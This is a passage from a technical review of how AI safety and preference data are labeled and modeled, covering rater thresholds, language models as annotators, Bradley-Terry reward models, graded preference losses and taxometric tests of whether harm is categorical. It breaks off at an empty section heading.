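Raters' own explanations are more direct evidence that they are judging different constructs. In *Just a Strange Pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues read 5,372 comments that the DIVE raters left on the images. Many raters gave poor image quality, distorted faces or a mismatch between the prompt and the picture as reasons for a harm rating. A rater who marks an image down for a badly drawn hand is judging its quality rather than applying a stricter standard of safety. But a third of the raters left no comments, so it's hard to say how common this is.

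### Experts and crowds at successive cut points

Moving a cut point is a good way to test whether two groups share a scale. Rastogi and colleagues took the majority or most common label from five trained experts for each image. For the crowd, they took each image's most common grade on a scale from 0 to 4, then used each grade in turn as the cut point, counting images at or above it as unsafe. At every cut point, they calculated how many of the crowd's unsafe images the experts had called safe, and how many of the experts' unsafe images the crowd had also called unsafe.

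No cut point brought the crowd roughly into line with the experts, because the mismatch depended on the type of harm. At every cut point, the crowd found bias in many images that the experts had passed, yet it gave a 0 to many violent images that the experts had called unsafe. A single shift in threshold can't make the crowd both stricter about bias and more lenient about violence. Either the two groups mean different things by harm, or they have a separate threshold for each type of harm.

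At almost every cut point, Latinx raters missed more of the images that experts judged unsafe than other ethnic groups did, and they also raised more false alarms. A higher threshold for calling an image unsafe would have led to more misses but fewer false alarms, so strictness alone can't explain this pattern, though noisier ratings could.

Of the images that the crowd considered unsafe, the experts had called 25% safe. This figure is weak evidence about experts in general, because the researchers had favored disputed images when choosing the sample. The five experts had unanimously called 44% of the original collection unsafe, but only 5.5% of the final sample. In DICES, by contrast, the raters judged text, and the experts called more conversations unsafe than the crowd did.

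*Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) examined how raters use the finer grades on the DIVE images and on 107,620 online comments rated for toxicity. It measured separation (how well a group's grades distinguish unsafe items from safe ones) and ordering (whether items are more likely to be unsafe at each higher grade). Judged against the experts' labels, Latinx and East Asian raters did about as well as others on separation but had the lowest scores for ordering. Among East Asian raters, the share of images that experts had called unsafe didn't rise consistently between grades 1 and 3.

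The scores depended heavily on the choice of standard. When the researchers used the other crowd raters' judgments as the standard, Black raters had the lowest scores on both measures, although they hadn't stood out under the experts' standard. A low score therefore means that a group disagrees with a particular standard, not that it's insensitive to harm.

Mishra and colleagues argue that item response theory hides such differences, because it puts all raters on one scale and treats the remaining variation as error. This is a fair criticism of relying on a Rasch scale alone, but their own measure of ordering also depends on where raters set their thresholds. With ratings from 0 to 4, the measure reaches its maximum of 1 only if the unsafe items begin near the middle of the scale. A group that separates safe from unsafe items perfectly, but draws the line between 0 and 1, scores 0.67.

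### Language models as raters

Developers increasingly use language models as annotators, and models can differ from people in the same ways people differ from one another. Sachdeva and Boudol had nine models answer the ten hate speech items for 5,990 comments and built a Rasch scale from the models' answers alone. This scale ranked the comments in nearly the same order as the human scale (rank correlation 0.916).

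The models used the grades less well, with disordered thresholds on the dehumanization, violence and genocide items. On the 70 clear examples, the models' agreement with one another (Krippendorff's alpha) was still 0.72 for dehumanization and 0.76 for violence, but only 0.55 for genocide. Raters can agree closely even when the grades don't work as an ordered scale, for example if they all skip the same middle grade.

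In Rasch papers, "severity" means a rater's threshold, so a rater with high severity needs more hatefulness before choosing a higher grade and flags fewer comments, not more. All nine models had lower thresholds than the median human and flagged comments more readily. Their thresholds ranged from −0.18 for GPT-5.4 to −1.27 for Llama 3.3 70B. For the same comment and item, Llama's odds of choosing the higher of two neighboring grades are therefore about three times GPT-5.4's.

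In a larger comparison of 33 models, more capable models tended to have higher thresholds and so flagged fewer comments (the threshold correlated at 0.52 with a general index of capability). Capability accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in thresholds, and the correlation may reflect changes in training over time as much as better judgment.

Models also differ from people in ways that strictness doesn't explain. All nine models labeled comments as hate speech more readily than their overall thresholds would predict, but they generally labeled comments as dehumanizing, violent or genocidal less readily than predicted. For one comment describing violence against disabled people, about 88% of both humans and models labeled it violent, but 75% of the humans and only 11% of the models labeled it a call for genocide. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that models read the extreme items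 more literally, which would mean that models and people were judging different things.

A model's threshold can also change with the order of the questions. When the researchers reversed the order, putting genocide first, thresholds rose significantly for four models, all at the less capable end of the group. The largest shift cut the odds of choosing a higher grade nearly in half.

### Should every threshold count equally?

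A Rasch model estimates annotators' thresholds without determining whose is right. *Subjective Isms?* (Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Talat, 2024) argues that this is a mistake for hate speech, because it gives equal validity to every position on racism or sexism. The paper separates offence, a personal experience, from hate, which depends on a culture's norms and stereotypes. On this view, people who see nothing sexist in the claim that women need protecting have failed to recognize a stereotype, rather than applying a high but legitimate threshold.

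The best reply is that one can measure a threshold without endorsing it. Sachdeva and colleagues avoid calling differences between annotators "bias", but they reject any sensitivity that favors white supremacy. They also suggest training annotators from majority groups to become as sensitive as the people the comments target, which requires knowing whose thresholds differ and by how much. Ignoring thresholds doesn't avoid the problem, because if raters share a scale, a majority vote adopts the median rater's threshold, which depends on whom the developer recruited.

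The objection seems right about which ratings should decide what a platform removes, but it doesn't settle whether hatefulness comes in degrees. Cercas Curry and colleagues themselves describe the norms as "inherently fuzzy at the border" and admit that finding annotators who can recognize every kind of hate may be impossible. Their most practical proposal is to label hate and offence separately, and to ask annotators whether a text refers to a stereotype about a group. This would also make raters' thresholds easier to study, because fewer raters would be answering different questions under the same label.

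## Are preferences between two answers a matter of degree?

Comparing two answers instead of rating each one separately largely cancels out differences in strictness between annotators, since a strict annotator is strict about both. But picking A over B doesn't record how much better A was, or whether preferences come in degrees at all. Developers who train reward models assume they do, and usually leave the model to infer the degree from the picks.

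### From picks to rewards

Developers usually build the reward model from a language model by replacing the final layer, which predicts words, with one that outputs a single number. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that training doesn't require a correct value for that number, only a record of which answer the labeler preferred.

The usual link between rewards and picks is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r is an answer's reward and σ(x) stands for 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), then

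P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

This equation has the same form as the latent trait equation for safety labels, with answer B's reward in place of the rater threshold. The chance of preferring A depends only on A's reward minus B's. It is 50% when the difference is 0, 55% when it is 0.2, and 95% when it is 3.

The training loss follows from this equation. If picks are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of the probabilities of the individual picks, and training looks for the rewards that make this product as large as possible. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and changing the sign turns it into something to minimize:

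loss for one pair = −log σ(r_winner − r_loser)

The loss is 0.60 when the preferred answer's reward is 0.2 higher than the other's, 0.05 when it is 3 higher, and 3.05 when it is 3 lower. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

The continuum is therefore built into the equation before anyone collects data. If answers came in just two kinds, the model could give every good answer a reward of 3 and every bad one 0, but training doesn't test whether two values would be enough. Other models are also possible. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the equation as a special case of a broader model, in which each answer's score varies at random and the answer with the higher score wins.

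### When picks reveal strength

Suppose an annotator compares two pairs of answers, with a reward gap of 0.2 in one pair and 3 in the other. The annotator has a 52% chance of picking A both times, which leaves two identical records.

Repeated votes would distinguish the two pairs. With 100 votes on each, A would get about 55 in the first pair and 95 in the second, and the logarithm of the odds recovers gaps of roughly 0.2 and 3. This works only because people are inconsistent. If A won all 100 votes, the gap could be 6 or 60. Comparing both answers with a third also helps. If A beats C 95% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, the gaps are 3 and 1. The gap between A and B is then 2, so A should beat B 88% of the time, even if nobody has compared them.

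Most preference datasets have a single vote on each pair, and few answers appear in several pairs. Any overlap between pairs then has to come from similar answers, because a neural network tends to give them similar rewards. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) tested this in *ResponseRank* with simulated choices, where they knew the true quality of every item. After training on only 50 choices, a Bradley-Terry model produced reward gaps whose sizes correlated at about 0.5 with the true quality gaps, even when the choices contained no noise. Binary choices can therefore reveal a fair amount about the strength of a preference if quality depends smoothly on features that many items share.

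Without such overlap, one consistent vote per pair doesn't show how strong the preference is. The loss keeps falling as the preferred answer's score lead grows, so training keeps widening the gap until something unrelated to the annotator's opinion stops it, such as the end of the training run.

Even with unlimited votes, the gap between two answers' Bradley-Terry rewards measures how reliably people pick one over the other. That is closer to the password scanner's certainty than to a difference in quality. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, compare correcting an obvious spelling mistake with replacing dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone would pick the better answer in both cases, so the gaps would be about the same, although the second correction matters far more.

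This limits what training on picks can achieve. In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) prove that even unlimited, error-free comparisons can leave a model far from the best one available. Suppose a model has three strategies for three equally common questions, but can't tell the questions apart and must use one strategy for all of them. Strategy A earns 1, 1 and 0 on the three questions, B earns 0, 0 and 1, and C earns 0.9 on each. C is best overall, with a total of 2.7 against 2 for A and 1 for B. But A wins four of its six comparisons, while C wins three and B wins two, so ordinary preference training chooses A. Backtracking, in which a model stops to revise its own reasoning, makes many answers slightly worse and a few much better. Zhao and colleagues think this is one reason preference training tends to suppress it.

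### Four ways to use graded preferences

The obvious remedy is to ask annotators how much better the winner is. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes three existing ways of including these grades in the loss. In the table, "gap" is the winner's reward minus the loser's.

| Method | Loss for one pair | Values for successively weaker preferences |
|---|---|---|
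| Margin | −log σ(gap − m) | m = 3, 2, 1, 0 |
| Loss weight | −m × log σ(gap) | m = 3, 2, 1 |
| Soft label | −p × log σ(gap) − (1 − p) × log σ(−gap) | p = 0.95, 0.85, 0.75, 0.65 |

A margin requires a bigger gap for a stronger preference, and a weight makes the pair count for more. But with either one, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, even if the annotator said "slightly better". A soft label sets a finite target, because its loss is lowest where σ(gap) = p, which is a gap of 1.1 for p = 0.75 and 2.9 for p = 0.95. Using one, however, means treating "significantly better" as "95% of people would pick this", and the spelling example shows that these are different.

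Afsharrad and colleagues object that developers choose all these numbers by hand, without any model of how annotators arrive at a grade. Their alternative is ordinal regression. It divides the line of possible gaps at several cut points, with one grade for each interval, and learns the cut points together with the rewards:

P(grade) = σ(upper cut point − gap) − σ(lower cut point − gap)

Here the gap is r_A − r_B, and the two outermost grades extend to infinity. Take invented cut points at −3, −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 3. If the gap is 3, the chance of "A better", the grade between 1.5 and 3, is σ(0) − σ(−1.5) = 0.50 − 0.18 = 0.32. The full set of probabilities, rounded, is:

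| Grade | Interval | Gap of 0.2 | Gap of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A much better | above 3 | 6% | 50% |
| A better | 1.5 to 3 | 16% | 32% |
| A slightly better | 0.5 to 1.5 | 21% | 11% |
| About equal | −0.5 to 0.5 | 24% | 5% |
| B slightly better | −1.5 to −0.5 | 18% | 2% |
| B better | −3 to −1.5 | 12% | 1% |
| B much better | below −3 | 4% | under 1% |

A single grade can now give a good deal of information about how strong a preference is. "A much better" is about nine times as likely with a gap of 3 as with a gap of 0.2, whereas a plain pick of A is only 1.7 times as likely. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the grade the annotator gave, so training on "A slightly better" moves the gap towards 1, whether it starts above or below.

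### Do strength labels make better reward models?

Afsharrad and colleagues trained three language models on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, two datasets whose annotators used seven grades. Their best version makes the cut points between grades symmetric around zero. On validation data from HelpSteer3, it predicted the exact grade about 55% of the time and came within one grade about 85% of the time. There is no baseline for the 85%, and always guessing a common grade might also come within one fairly often.

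The comparison with the older methods used 448 test examples from HelpSteer2, where the scores were lower:

| Method | Exact grade | Within one grade |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal regression | 29.7% | 72.5% |
| Margin | 16.1% | 48.7% |
| Soft label | 12.9% | 47.8% |
| Loss weight | 10.9% | 37.1% |

The older methods don't predict grades, so the researchers fitted cut points to them after training, using the same training examples. Reward gaps are often larger on training examples than on new ones, so these cut points were probably in the wrong places. Fitting them on new examples would have been a fairer test.

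Developers predict grades mostly to rank answers correctly, and symmetric ordinal regression has a less consistent advantage in ranking than in predicting grades. It had the best average in seven of 12 combinations of model, dataset and benchmark. With the Llama model trained on HelpSteer2, it scored 0.843 on the RewardBench benchmark, compared with 0.802 for the best older method, but with the Zephyr model it scored 0.768, compared with 0.807.

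Each result comes from a single training run, and differences of this size may be chance. When the researchers moved 75% of the Llama model's training labels up or down by one grade, its RewardBench average fell from 0.843 to 0.808. When they moved all the labels, the average was 0.846. Moving more labels shouldn't improve the score, so separate runs probably vary by several points. The result also suggests that the exact grades contribute little to ranking.

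In a separate comparison on RewardBench, ordinal regression made 282 ranking errors and plain Bradley-Terry made 433. When ordinal regression ranked a pair wrongly, it scored the rejected answer 0.50 higher on average, compared with 3.83 for Bradley-Terry. Some of the difference between those margins is likely due to scale, because the ordinal method penalizes large cut points, which keeps all its rewards small.

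Kaufmann and colleagues found much less benefit from stated preference strength. Their method, ResponseRank, sorts a group of comparisons from strongest to weakest preference and trains the reward model to leave a larger gap between the two answers' scores when the preference is stronger. It uses only the order, so nobody has to decide how many points "clearly better" is worth. They applied it to MultiPref, a dataset in which four annotators judged each pair and called their preference slight or clear. They averaged the scores on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark, over 30 training runs.

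| Source of the strength ranking | Score |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary Bradley-Terry) | 52.6 |
| Stated strength, slight or clear | 53.2 |
| Agreement among the four annotators | 55.6 |
| Time taken to answer | 47.2 |
| Random order | 47.7 |

Stated strength added 0.6 points, with a p-value of 0.414, so a difference at least this large would occur about 41% of the time if stated strength had no effect. Stated strength still did far better than a random order, so the annotators' statements carried some information. But because there were only two grades, a third of the comparisons had no partner of different strength to rank against.

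On held-out MultiPref comparisons, using stated preference strength raised accuracy from 70.9% to 73.9%. Stopping ordinary training after two passes through the data instead of three gave 74.2%, and even the random order gave 72.2%. Much of the gain on MultiPref may therefore come from less overfitting rather than from information about preference strength.

Agreement was the only signal that clearly helped on RewardBench 2, but it partly reflects stated strength, because a clear preference counts as 1 and a slight one as 0.5 in the average over the four annotators. ResponseRank with agreement matched ordinary training with about 30% fewer pairs, but it needed nearly three times as many annotations because each pair was annotated four times. The training method also mattered, since using the same agreement scores as soft labels gained only 0.5 points, which was not significant.

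Response time did no better than a random order, and the correlation between speed and agreement was only about 0.05. People often decide faster when a preference is strong, but MultiPref's annotators also had to write justifications and answer other questions, and they took longer on longer texts.

The case for collecting strength labels looks promising but modest. I would give more weight to the study with 30 runs than to the one with a single run.

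Neither study shows whether quality itself is a matter of degree. Even if answers were simply acceptable or unacceptable, annotators would presumably say "much better" when only one answer in a pair was acceptable and "slightly better" otherwise, and those grades would also help a reward model.

### More than one ordering

A single reward per answer also assumes that all answers can be ranked on one scale. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested this assumption on the choices of seven language models. Each model compared every pair within four sets: 50 jokes, 50 people in a dilemma about whom a runaway car should hit, 50 cities by population and 50 isotopes by half-life. The researchers repeated each comparison with different wordings and with the two options in both orders.

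If preferences come from a single ranking with independent noise, then when A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, A must beat C at least 70% of the time. The models broke this rule more often than sampling noise could explain, and the excess remained when the researchers held wording and order fixed. In the car dilemma, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

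A mixture of consistent orderings can produce such a cycle. Suppose a model follows one of three orderings at random: A-B-C, B-C-A or C-A-B. Then A beats B two times in three, B beats C two times in three, and C beats A two times in three. No set of rewards can reproduce this, because A's reward would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's.

Chawla and colleagues therefore fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley-Terry models, each with its own rewards and chance of a random choice. They held out a fifth of the pairs at a time to test it. In most cases the mixture predicted the held-out pairs at least as well as a single ordering did, with the largest gains on the car dilemma and the half-lives.

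Human answers to the car dilemma also split into three orderings. The largest, with 59% of the weight, prioritized children and pregnant women. The second, with 26%, prioritized law-abiding and high-status people, and the third had the remaining 15%. A reward model trained on all these choices would learn a compromise that few people may hold.

A model can need several orderings without having several sets of values. Cities have only one correct order by population, yet four of the seven models needed more than one ordering for them. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third in two of its orderings and 41st in the main one, which looks like confusion about Denver. The mixture also doesn't explain every cycle. Gemma 4 31B broke the adding-up rule in the car dilemma, even though the mixture gave it only one ordering. The researchers acknowledge that they can't distinguish multiple orderings from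 noise that is correlated across comparisons.

### Ties and answers that cannot be compared

The Bradley-Terry model has no outcome for a tie, so developers often discard ties. Kaufmann and colleagues dropped 26% of MultiPref's annotations for this reason, although a tie is good evidence that the gap between the two answers is small. Ordinal regression keeps ties as the middle grade.

Annotators may also choose "about equal" when they can't compare two answers. They may find a warm, vague answer neither better than, worse than nor equal to a cold, precise one, because no common scale seems to apply. Philosophers test for this with the small-improvement argument. Suppose someone fixes a typo in the warm answer, and people prefer the new version to the old one 95% of the time. If the two original answers were equal in reward, the corrected one should also beat the precise answer 95% of the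 time. If the votes stay near 50%, a single reward scale can't describe all three answers. The original pair may be incomparable, or annotators may differ in how much weight they give each quality.

### Rewards that are plausibly yes or no

Some rewards don't depend on opinion. A formal proof passes or fails the proof checker, a program passes or fails its tests, and a closed exam question has a right answer. Zhao and colleagues point out that the biggest advances in reasoning have come from training on rewards like these. A yes-or-no label loses nothing when only correctness matters, but using one for the quality of a travel plan discards most of what a user cares about.

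The category covers only the property that the checker tests. Two valid proofs can differ in clarity, and two programs that pass the same tests can differ in speed or security. A program that passes nine out of ten tests is partly right in a way that a proof with a broken step usually isn't. A model's chance of producing a correct proof is also a matter of degree, even though each proof is either correct or not.

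### Testing preference data for classes

Few studies seem to have tested whether preference data contain classes. The mixture model of Chawla and colleagues is a partial test, since it compares one ordering with several. It is close to a factor mixture model and is not a taxometric analysis. Its classes are ways of judging, so it doesn't test whether good answers form a taxon.

Whitfill and Slocum provide less direct evidence. They asked five annotators how much money they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one, for more than 25,000 pairs. The amounts formed one smooth peak. If answers fell into two sharply separate kinds, the amounts should have formed one cluster near zero, for pairs of the same kind, and another further out, for pairs of different kinds. The single peak is weak evidence against two such kinds, though noise and differences in importance between prompts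 could have blurred the clusters. Whitfill and Slocum also argue that the peak is evidence against Bradley-Terry because it is narrower than a logistic curve. That seems less convincing, since Bradley-Terry specifies the noise in judging one pair, not how the gap between answers varies across pairs.

A sharper test would use chains of nearly equal answers. On a continuum, small gaps add up. If each answer beats the next 55% of the time, the first should beat the sixteenth 95% of the time, because fifteen gaps of 0.2 in log-odds add up to 3. If the answers belong to one class and don't differ within it, the first and the sixteenth should split the votes evenly. Researchers would need many votes on overlapping pairs, which few chatbot datasets provide. MultiPref has four votes per pair but only about two pairs per prompt, too few to form a chain.

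## How would a safety dataset be put to the test?

Existing statistical methods could test whether harmful text forms a category. Ruscio and Wang's free software package, RTaxometrics, checks the data, simulates the comparison samples and calculates the CCFI in a few commands. Most of the work would be collecting suitable ratings, which datasets built for training classifiers rarely contain.

### Choosing the texts and the questions

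The researcher first picks one construct and one population of texts. "Harm" is too broad, because a sample that mixes insults with weapon instructions could split into groups by topic even if both vary by degree. The level of threat in private messages that users of one forum reported in March is narrow enough. A random sample of those messages supports a conclusion about reported messages, but not about all messages.

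The next step is to choose the indicators. For threats, annotators could grade how explicitly a message mentions injury, how capable the writer seems of carrying out the threat, how frightened a recipient would be, and how determined the writer sounds. Each question needs at least four ordered answers and should not mention "safe" and "unsafe" texts, since raters who expect two classes tend to give ratings that fall into two classes.

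A pilot is worthwhile because some questions will probably turn out too weak. In *Clarifying Boundaries of Binge Eating Disorder and Psychiatric Comorbidity*, Hilbert, Wilfley and colleagues (2010) had to drop two of their four signs of binge eating disorder because those two separated patients from other women too poorly. The remaining two indicators were enough to run MAMBAC and MAXSLOPE, a substitute for MAXEIG, but not MAXEIG itself or L-Mode. In *The Latent Structure of Autistic Traits*, James, Dubey and colleagues (2016) had similar trouble with eight groups of questionnaire items and merged them into four broader indicators, which kept most of the items in use.

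It also helps if the indicators come from different kinds of sources. Frazier, Chetcuti and colleagues (2023), in *Categorical versus dimensional structure of autism spectrum disorder*, built ten sets of indicators from eye tracking, clinicians' observations and parents' questionnaires. The average CCFI was above 0.50 for all ten sets, which the habits of one group of raters can't easily explain. It was above 0.60 for only six, so the other four would be inconclusive under the wider band. For harmful instructions, the equivalent of eye tracking might be a test of how far people get when they follow the instructions.

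### Why one safe-or-unsafe label is not enough

A dataset with one safe-or-unsafe label per text gives the researcher a single number to work with, the share of texts labeled unsafe. Suppose it is 20%. At least three explanations fit perfectly:

- 20% of texts belong to a taxon, and annotators always recognize it.
- 14% of texts belong to a taxon, and annotators mark 80% of its members and 10% of other texts.
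- Harm severity follows a bell curve, and the top fifth lies above the annotators' threshold.

A billion more texts wouldn't help, because all three explanations would still predict 20%. The dataset also has no other indicators whose covariance could be compared from window to window. Several yes-or-no labels per text contain more information, but if annotators have similar thresholds, the vote shares can form two humps even when the labels measure a continuum.

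### How suitable are existing datasets?

Three of the best candidates are Measuring Hate Speech, PluriHarms and DIVE. Another is DICES, a set of conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023, *DICES Dataset*). *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) offers graded ratings of helpfulness, and *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) offers grades of severity.

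| Dataset | Cases (at least 300) | Indicators (at least 3) | Ordered values (at least 4) | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring Hate Speech | 39,565 comments in the public release | 10 items | 5 for nine items, 3 for the other | One annotator answers all ten items; extremes oversampled |
| PluriHarms | 150 prompts | 1 question | 0 to 100 | Too few prompts and questions |
| DIVE | 1,000 images with prompts | 2 questions | 5 | Mostly disputed images |
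| DICES-350 | 350 conversations | 16 criteria | Yes, no or unsure | Criteria cover different constructs |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,362 answers | 5 attributes | 5 | Attributes overlap too much or too little |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 265,000 question-answer pairs | 1 severity grade and 19 harm types | 4 for severity, counting "safe" | Only one graded indicator |

Measuring Hate Speech is the most promising dataset. Hugging Face's *Dataset card for Measuring Hate Speech* lists 135,556 sets of ratings in the public release, an average of 3.4 per comment. Ordinary comments must average fewer, because the reference comments that annotators shared have hundreds each. But the release identifies the annotator behind every rating, so a researcher could take the insult grade from one person, the respect grade from another and the humiliation grade from a third. Even if only one comment in ten had three annotators,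 almost 4,000 comments could be used this way.

HelpSteer2 is less suitable for this test than the table suggests. Helpfulness and correctness correlate too strongly, at 0.94. For two equally common groups to produce that correlation, with a correlation within each group no higher than the recommended 0.30, the groups would have to be almost seven standard deviations apart. Complexity and verbosity correlate too weakly with helpfulness, at 0.18 and 0.06. The average coherence score is 3.64 out of 4, close to the ceiling. Wang and colleagues also removed answers whose helpfulness grades differed by more than two points. This makes sense for training a reward model, but it may have removed borderline answers that a test of structure needs.

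DICES-350 has 104 raters after quality checks, and each of them rated every conversation. A researcher could divide them into four panels and use each panel's share of "unsafe" votes as an indicator. But the panels would all be answering the same question. If the conversations within a group varied in severity, the panels would agree about that too, so the indicators would probably be too highly correlated within groups. Splitting the raters in PluriHarms or DIVE would create the same problem. DICES is more useful as an outside criterion, because experts separately graded each of the 350 conversations as benign, debatable, moderate or extreme.

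New annotators could answer several graded questions about a sample of the answers in PKU-SafeRLHF. However, Ji and colleagues instructed a language model to write prompts at three levels of harm, from minor to severe, so their instructions partly determined how severity is distributed.

### Traps in AI data

Developers like to collect clear examples of safe and unsafe text, and a sample with few borderline cases can look like two groups. Published taxometric studies have this weakness too. James and colleagues recruited 27% of their sample on Reddit, partly in forums about autism, so their CCFIs of 0.67 to 0.86 may partly reflect whom they recruited. The best remedy is a random sample of real texts. For an existing dataset, removing some of the extreme texts also works if the developers recorded each text's chance of selection. In the earlier example of 10,000 comments, the sample included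 only one in five of the middle comments, so keeping one in five of the extreme comments as well leaves about 2,000 comments in their natural proportions.

Using the same annotator for every question creates a different problem, because annotators who find a message upsetting may give it high grades on everything. Suppose 40% of the variation in each answer within a group comes from the annotator's general strictness. The answers will then correlate at 0.40 within the group, even if all its messages are equally threatening. That correlation is above the recommended limit and makes a real taxon harder to detect. Giving each question to a different annotator solves the problem without requiring more answers, but four people have to read each message instead of one.

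Near-duplicates are common because language models and spammers both produce many versions of the same text. Fifty versions of one threat would get almost identical ratings and could appear as a separate hump in L-Mode. Near-duplicates also reduce the effective sample size. If 1,000 texts consist of five variants each of 200 originals, and the ratings of variants correlate at 0.6, the sample is equivalent to about 1,000 / (1 + 4 × 0.6) = 294 independent texts, just below the minimum. A researcher should group texts by wording and source prompt, then keep one from each group. Li and colleagues came close to this by allowing at most two variants of each original prompt, whereas PKU-SafeRLHF has about six answers per prompt.

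It's better to study rare harms in a narrower population where they are more common, because a bigger random sample doesn't raise their share. If 1% of messages are threats, a random sample of 5,000 should contain the required 50 threats, but they will still be far below 10% of the sample. Suppose users report 90% of threats and 5% of other messages. About 15% of reported messages will then be threats, so a sample of 1,000 reported messages should contain around 150. The researcher shouldn't select messages by their scores on the indicators, because that would change how the indicators correlate.

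Guard-model scores are tempting indicators because they are cheap and look continuous. But training on yes-or-no labels rewards a model for giving unsafe texts scores near 1 and safe texts scores near 0. Suppose harm severity follows a bell curve, the labelers' cut point is at its center, and a guard model learns the function

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−8z))

where z is the number of standard deviations above the cut point. Only 22% of texts will score between 0.1 and 0.9, and the rest will pile up at the two ends, although severity itself has no gap. Converting the scores to log-odds would undo the distortion in this example. It can't restore differences that a model never learned because they didn't affect the labels. Human ratings are safer, as are scores from a model trained on graded ratings.

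Frazier and colleagues faced a similar problem, because some of their eye-tracking indicators were predictions of whether a child had an autism diagnosis. One set of these indicators had an average CCFI of 0.63. When the team used the same measurements to predict graded autism scores instead, the CCFI fell to 0.52. The drop suggests that training on a yes-or-no label raised the CCFI, but the evidence is mixed. The graded version separated the groups less well, a second pair of indicator sets had a CCFI of 0.56 with either kind of prediction, and results from the raw eye-tracking measurements also favored a category.

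### Setting the rules in advance

After checking the data, the researcher runs MAMBAC, MAXEIG and L-Mode with simulated comparison data, then fits class, trait and mixture models to the same ratings. Deciding beforehand what will count as an answer prevents anyone from choosing the band or model that gives the result they hoped for. One reasonable set of rules is:

| Verdict | Average CCFI | Model comparison |
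|---|---|---|
| Taxon | Above 0.60 | A two-group model, with or without variation inside the groups, beats the continuum by at least 10 BIC points |
| Dimension | Below 0.40 | The continuum beats every two-group model by at least 10 BIC points |
| No verdict | Any other combination | Any other combination |

The last step is to check the results against an outside criterion that plays no part in the ratings, such as whether the recipient of a message blocked the sender. As with readers leaving a discussion, the most useful comparison is between messages in the same group, though a difference there is compatible with either a category or a continuum. In the autism study, a total score from the main eye-tracking indicators correlated with IQ at −0.33, compared with −0.25 for membership in the latent classes and −0.19 for the taxometric groups. Severity was therefore informative even where the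 CCFI favored a category.

The researcher should report every result, including those that don't fit. *Dimensional Latent Structure of Callous-Unemotional Traits in German Adolescents* is a good example. It reports CCFIs for four sets of indicators in the whole sample, in boys and in girls, and all 12 averages are between 0.25 and 0.38. This detail also lets readers catch a mistake. According to the text, the "overwhelming majority" of group separations in the three-indicator sets exceeded 1.25. But in one of these sets, the three separations for the whole sample averaged 1.16, with a low of 0.86 and a high of 1.64. The third must have been 0.98, so two of the three fell short. This makes the dimensional result a little less secure, because weak indicators can hide a taxon.

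Hilbert and colleagues asked 24 people who didn't know the hypotheses to judge their MAMBAC curves. All 24 saw a taxon in the curve for binge eating disorder, but only 16 did for mood and anxiety disorders. Hilbert and colleagues describe the second result as ambiguous in their results section, but list both as taxa in the abstract. Researchers should describe an unclear result as unclear in the abstract too.

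### A constructed example with 1,000 texts

The numbers in this example are invented. A forum's operators want to know whether threats form a category among the private messages users report. A researcher removes near-duplicates, draws 1,000 reported messages at random, and adopts the rules above.

Annotators answer the four questions about explicitness, ability, fear and determination on scales from 0 to 4. Three people answer each question about a message, and nobody answers two questions about the same message. Adding the three answers gives each indicator 13 possible values, from 0 to 12. The forum's moderators think that about 20% of reported messages are threats, so the researcher provisionally puts the 200 highest-scoring messages in the taxon.

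| Check | Result | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 1,000 | At least 300 |
| Provisional taxon | 200, or 20% | At least 50 and 10% |
| Indicators | 4 | At least 3 |
| Values per indicator | 13 | At least 4 |
| Average separation (d) | 1.59 | At least 1.25 |
| Average correlation in provisional taxon | −0.02 | At most 0.30 |
| Average correlation in provisional complement | 0.27 | At most 0.30 |

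The data pass every check, but data from a continuum could too. If four indicators of a bell-shaped continuum all correlate at 0.45, treating the highest-scoring fifth as a separate group produces the same separation and the same correlations.

The researcher then runs the three procedures. FitDim and FitCat are the distances from the simulated dimensional and categorical curves.

| Procedure | FitDim | FitCat | CCFI |
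|---|---|---|---|
| MAMBAC | 0.040 | 0.050 | 0.44 |
| MAXEIG | 0.033 | 0.027 | 0.55 |
| L-Mode | 0.021 | 0.020 | 0.51 |

The average CCFI is 0.50, the most ambiguous value possible. Both structures have small misfits for every procedure, so the result is ambiguous because they predict nearly the same curves with these indicators.

The researcher compares four models that differ only in how the latent variable, threat, is distributed. All four have the same 48 thresholds between grades (12 per indicator) and four sharpness parameters.

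| Distribution of threat | Parameters | Log-likelihood | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two values (two classes) | 53 | −8,342.0 | 17,050 |
| Three values (three classes) | 55 | −8,311.5 | 17,003 |
| One bell curve (continuum) | 52 | −8,310.0 | 16,979 |
| Two bell curves (factor mixture) | 55 | −8,301.5 | 16,983 |

The two-class model is 71 points behind the continuum, so the messages probably don't fall into two groups with no variation inside them. But the continuum leads the factor mixture by only 4 points, which is too little to choose between them under the rules set in advance. Reported messages could vary smoothly in threat, or they could form two overlapping groups whose members vary a good deal.

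### What to do with an ambiguous result

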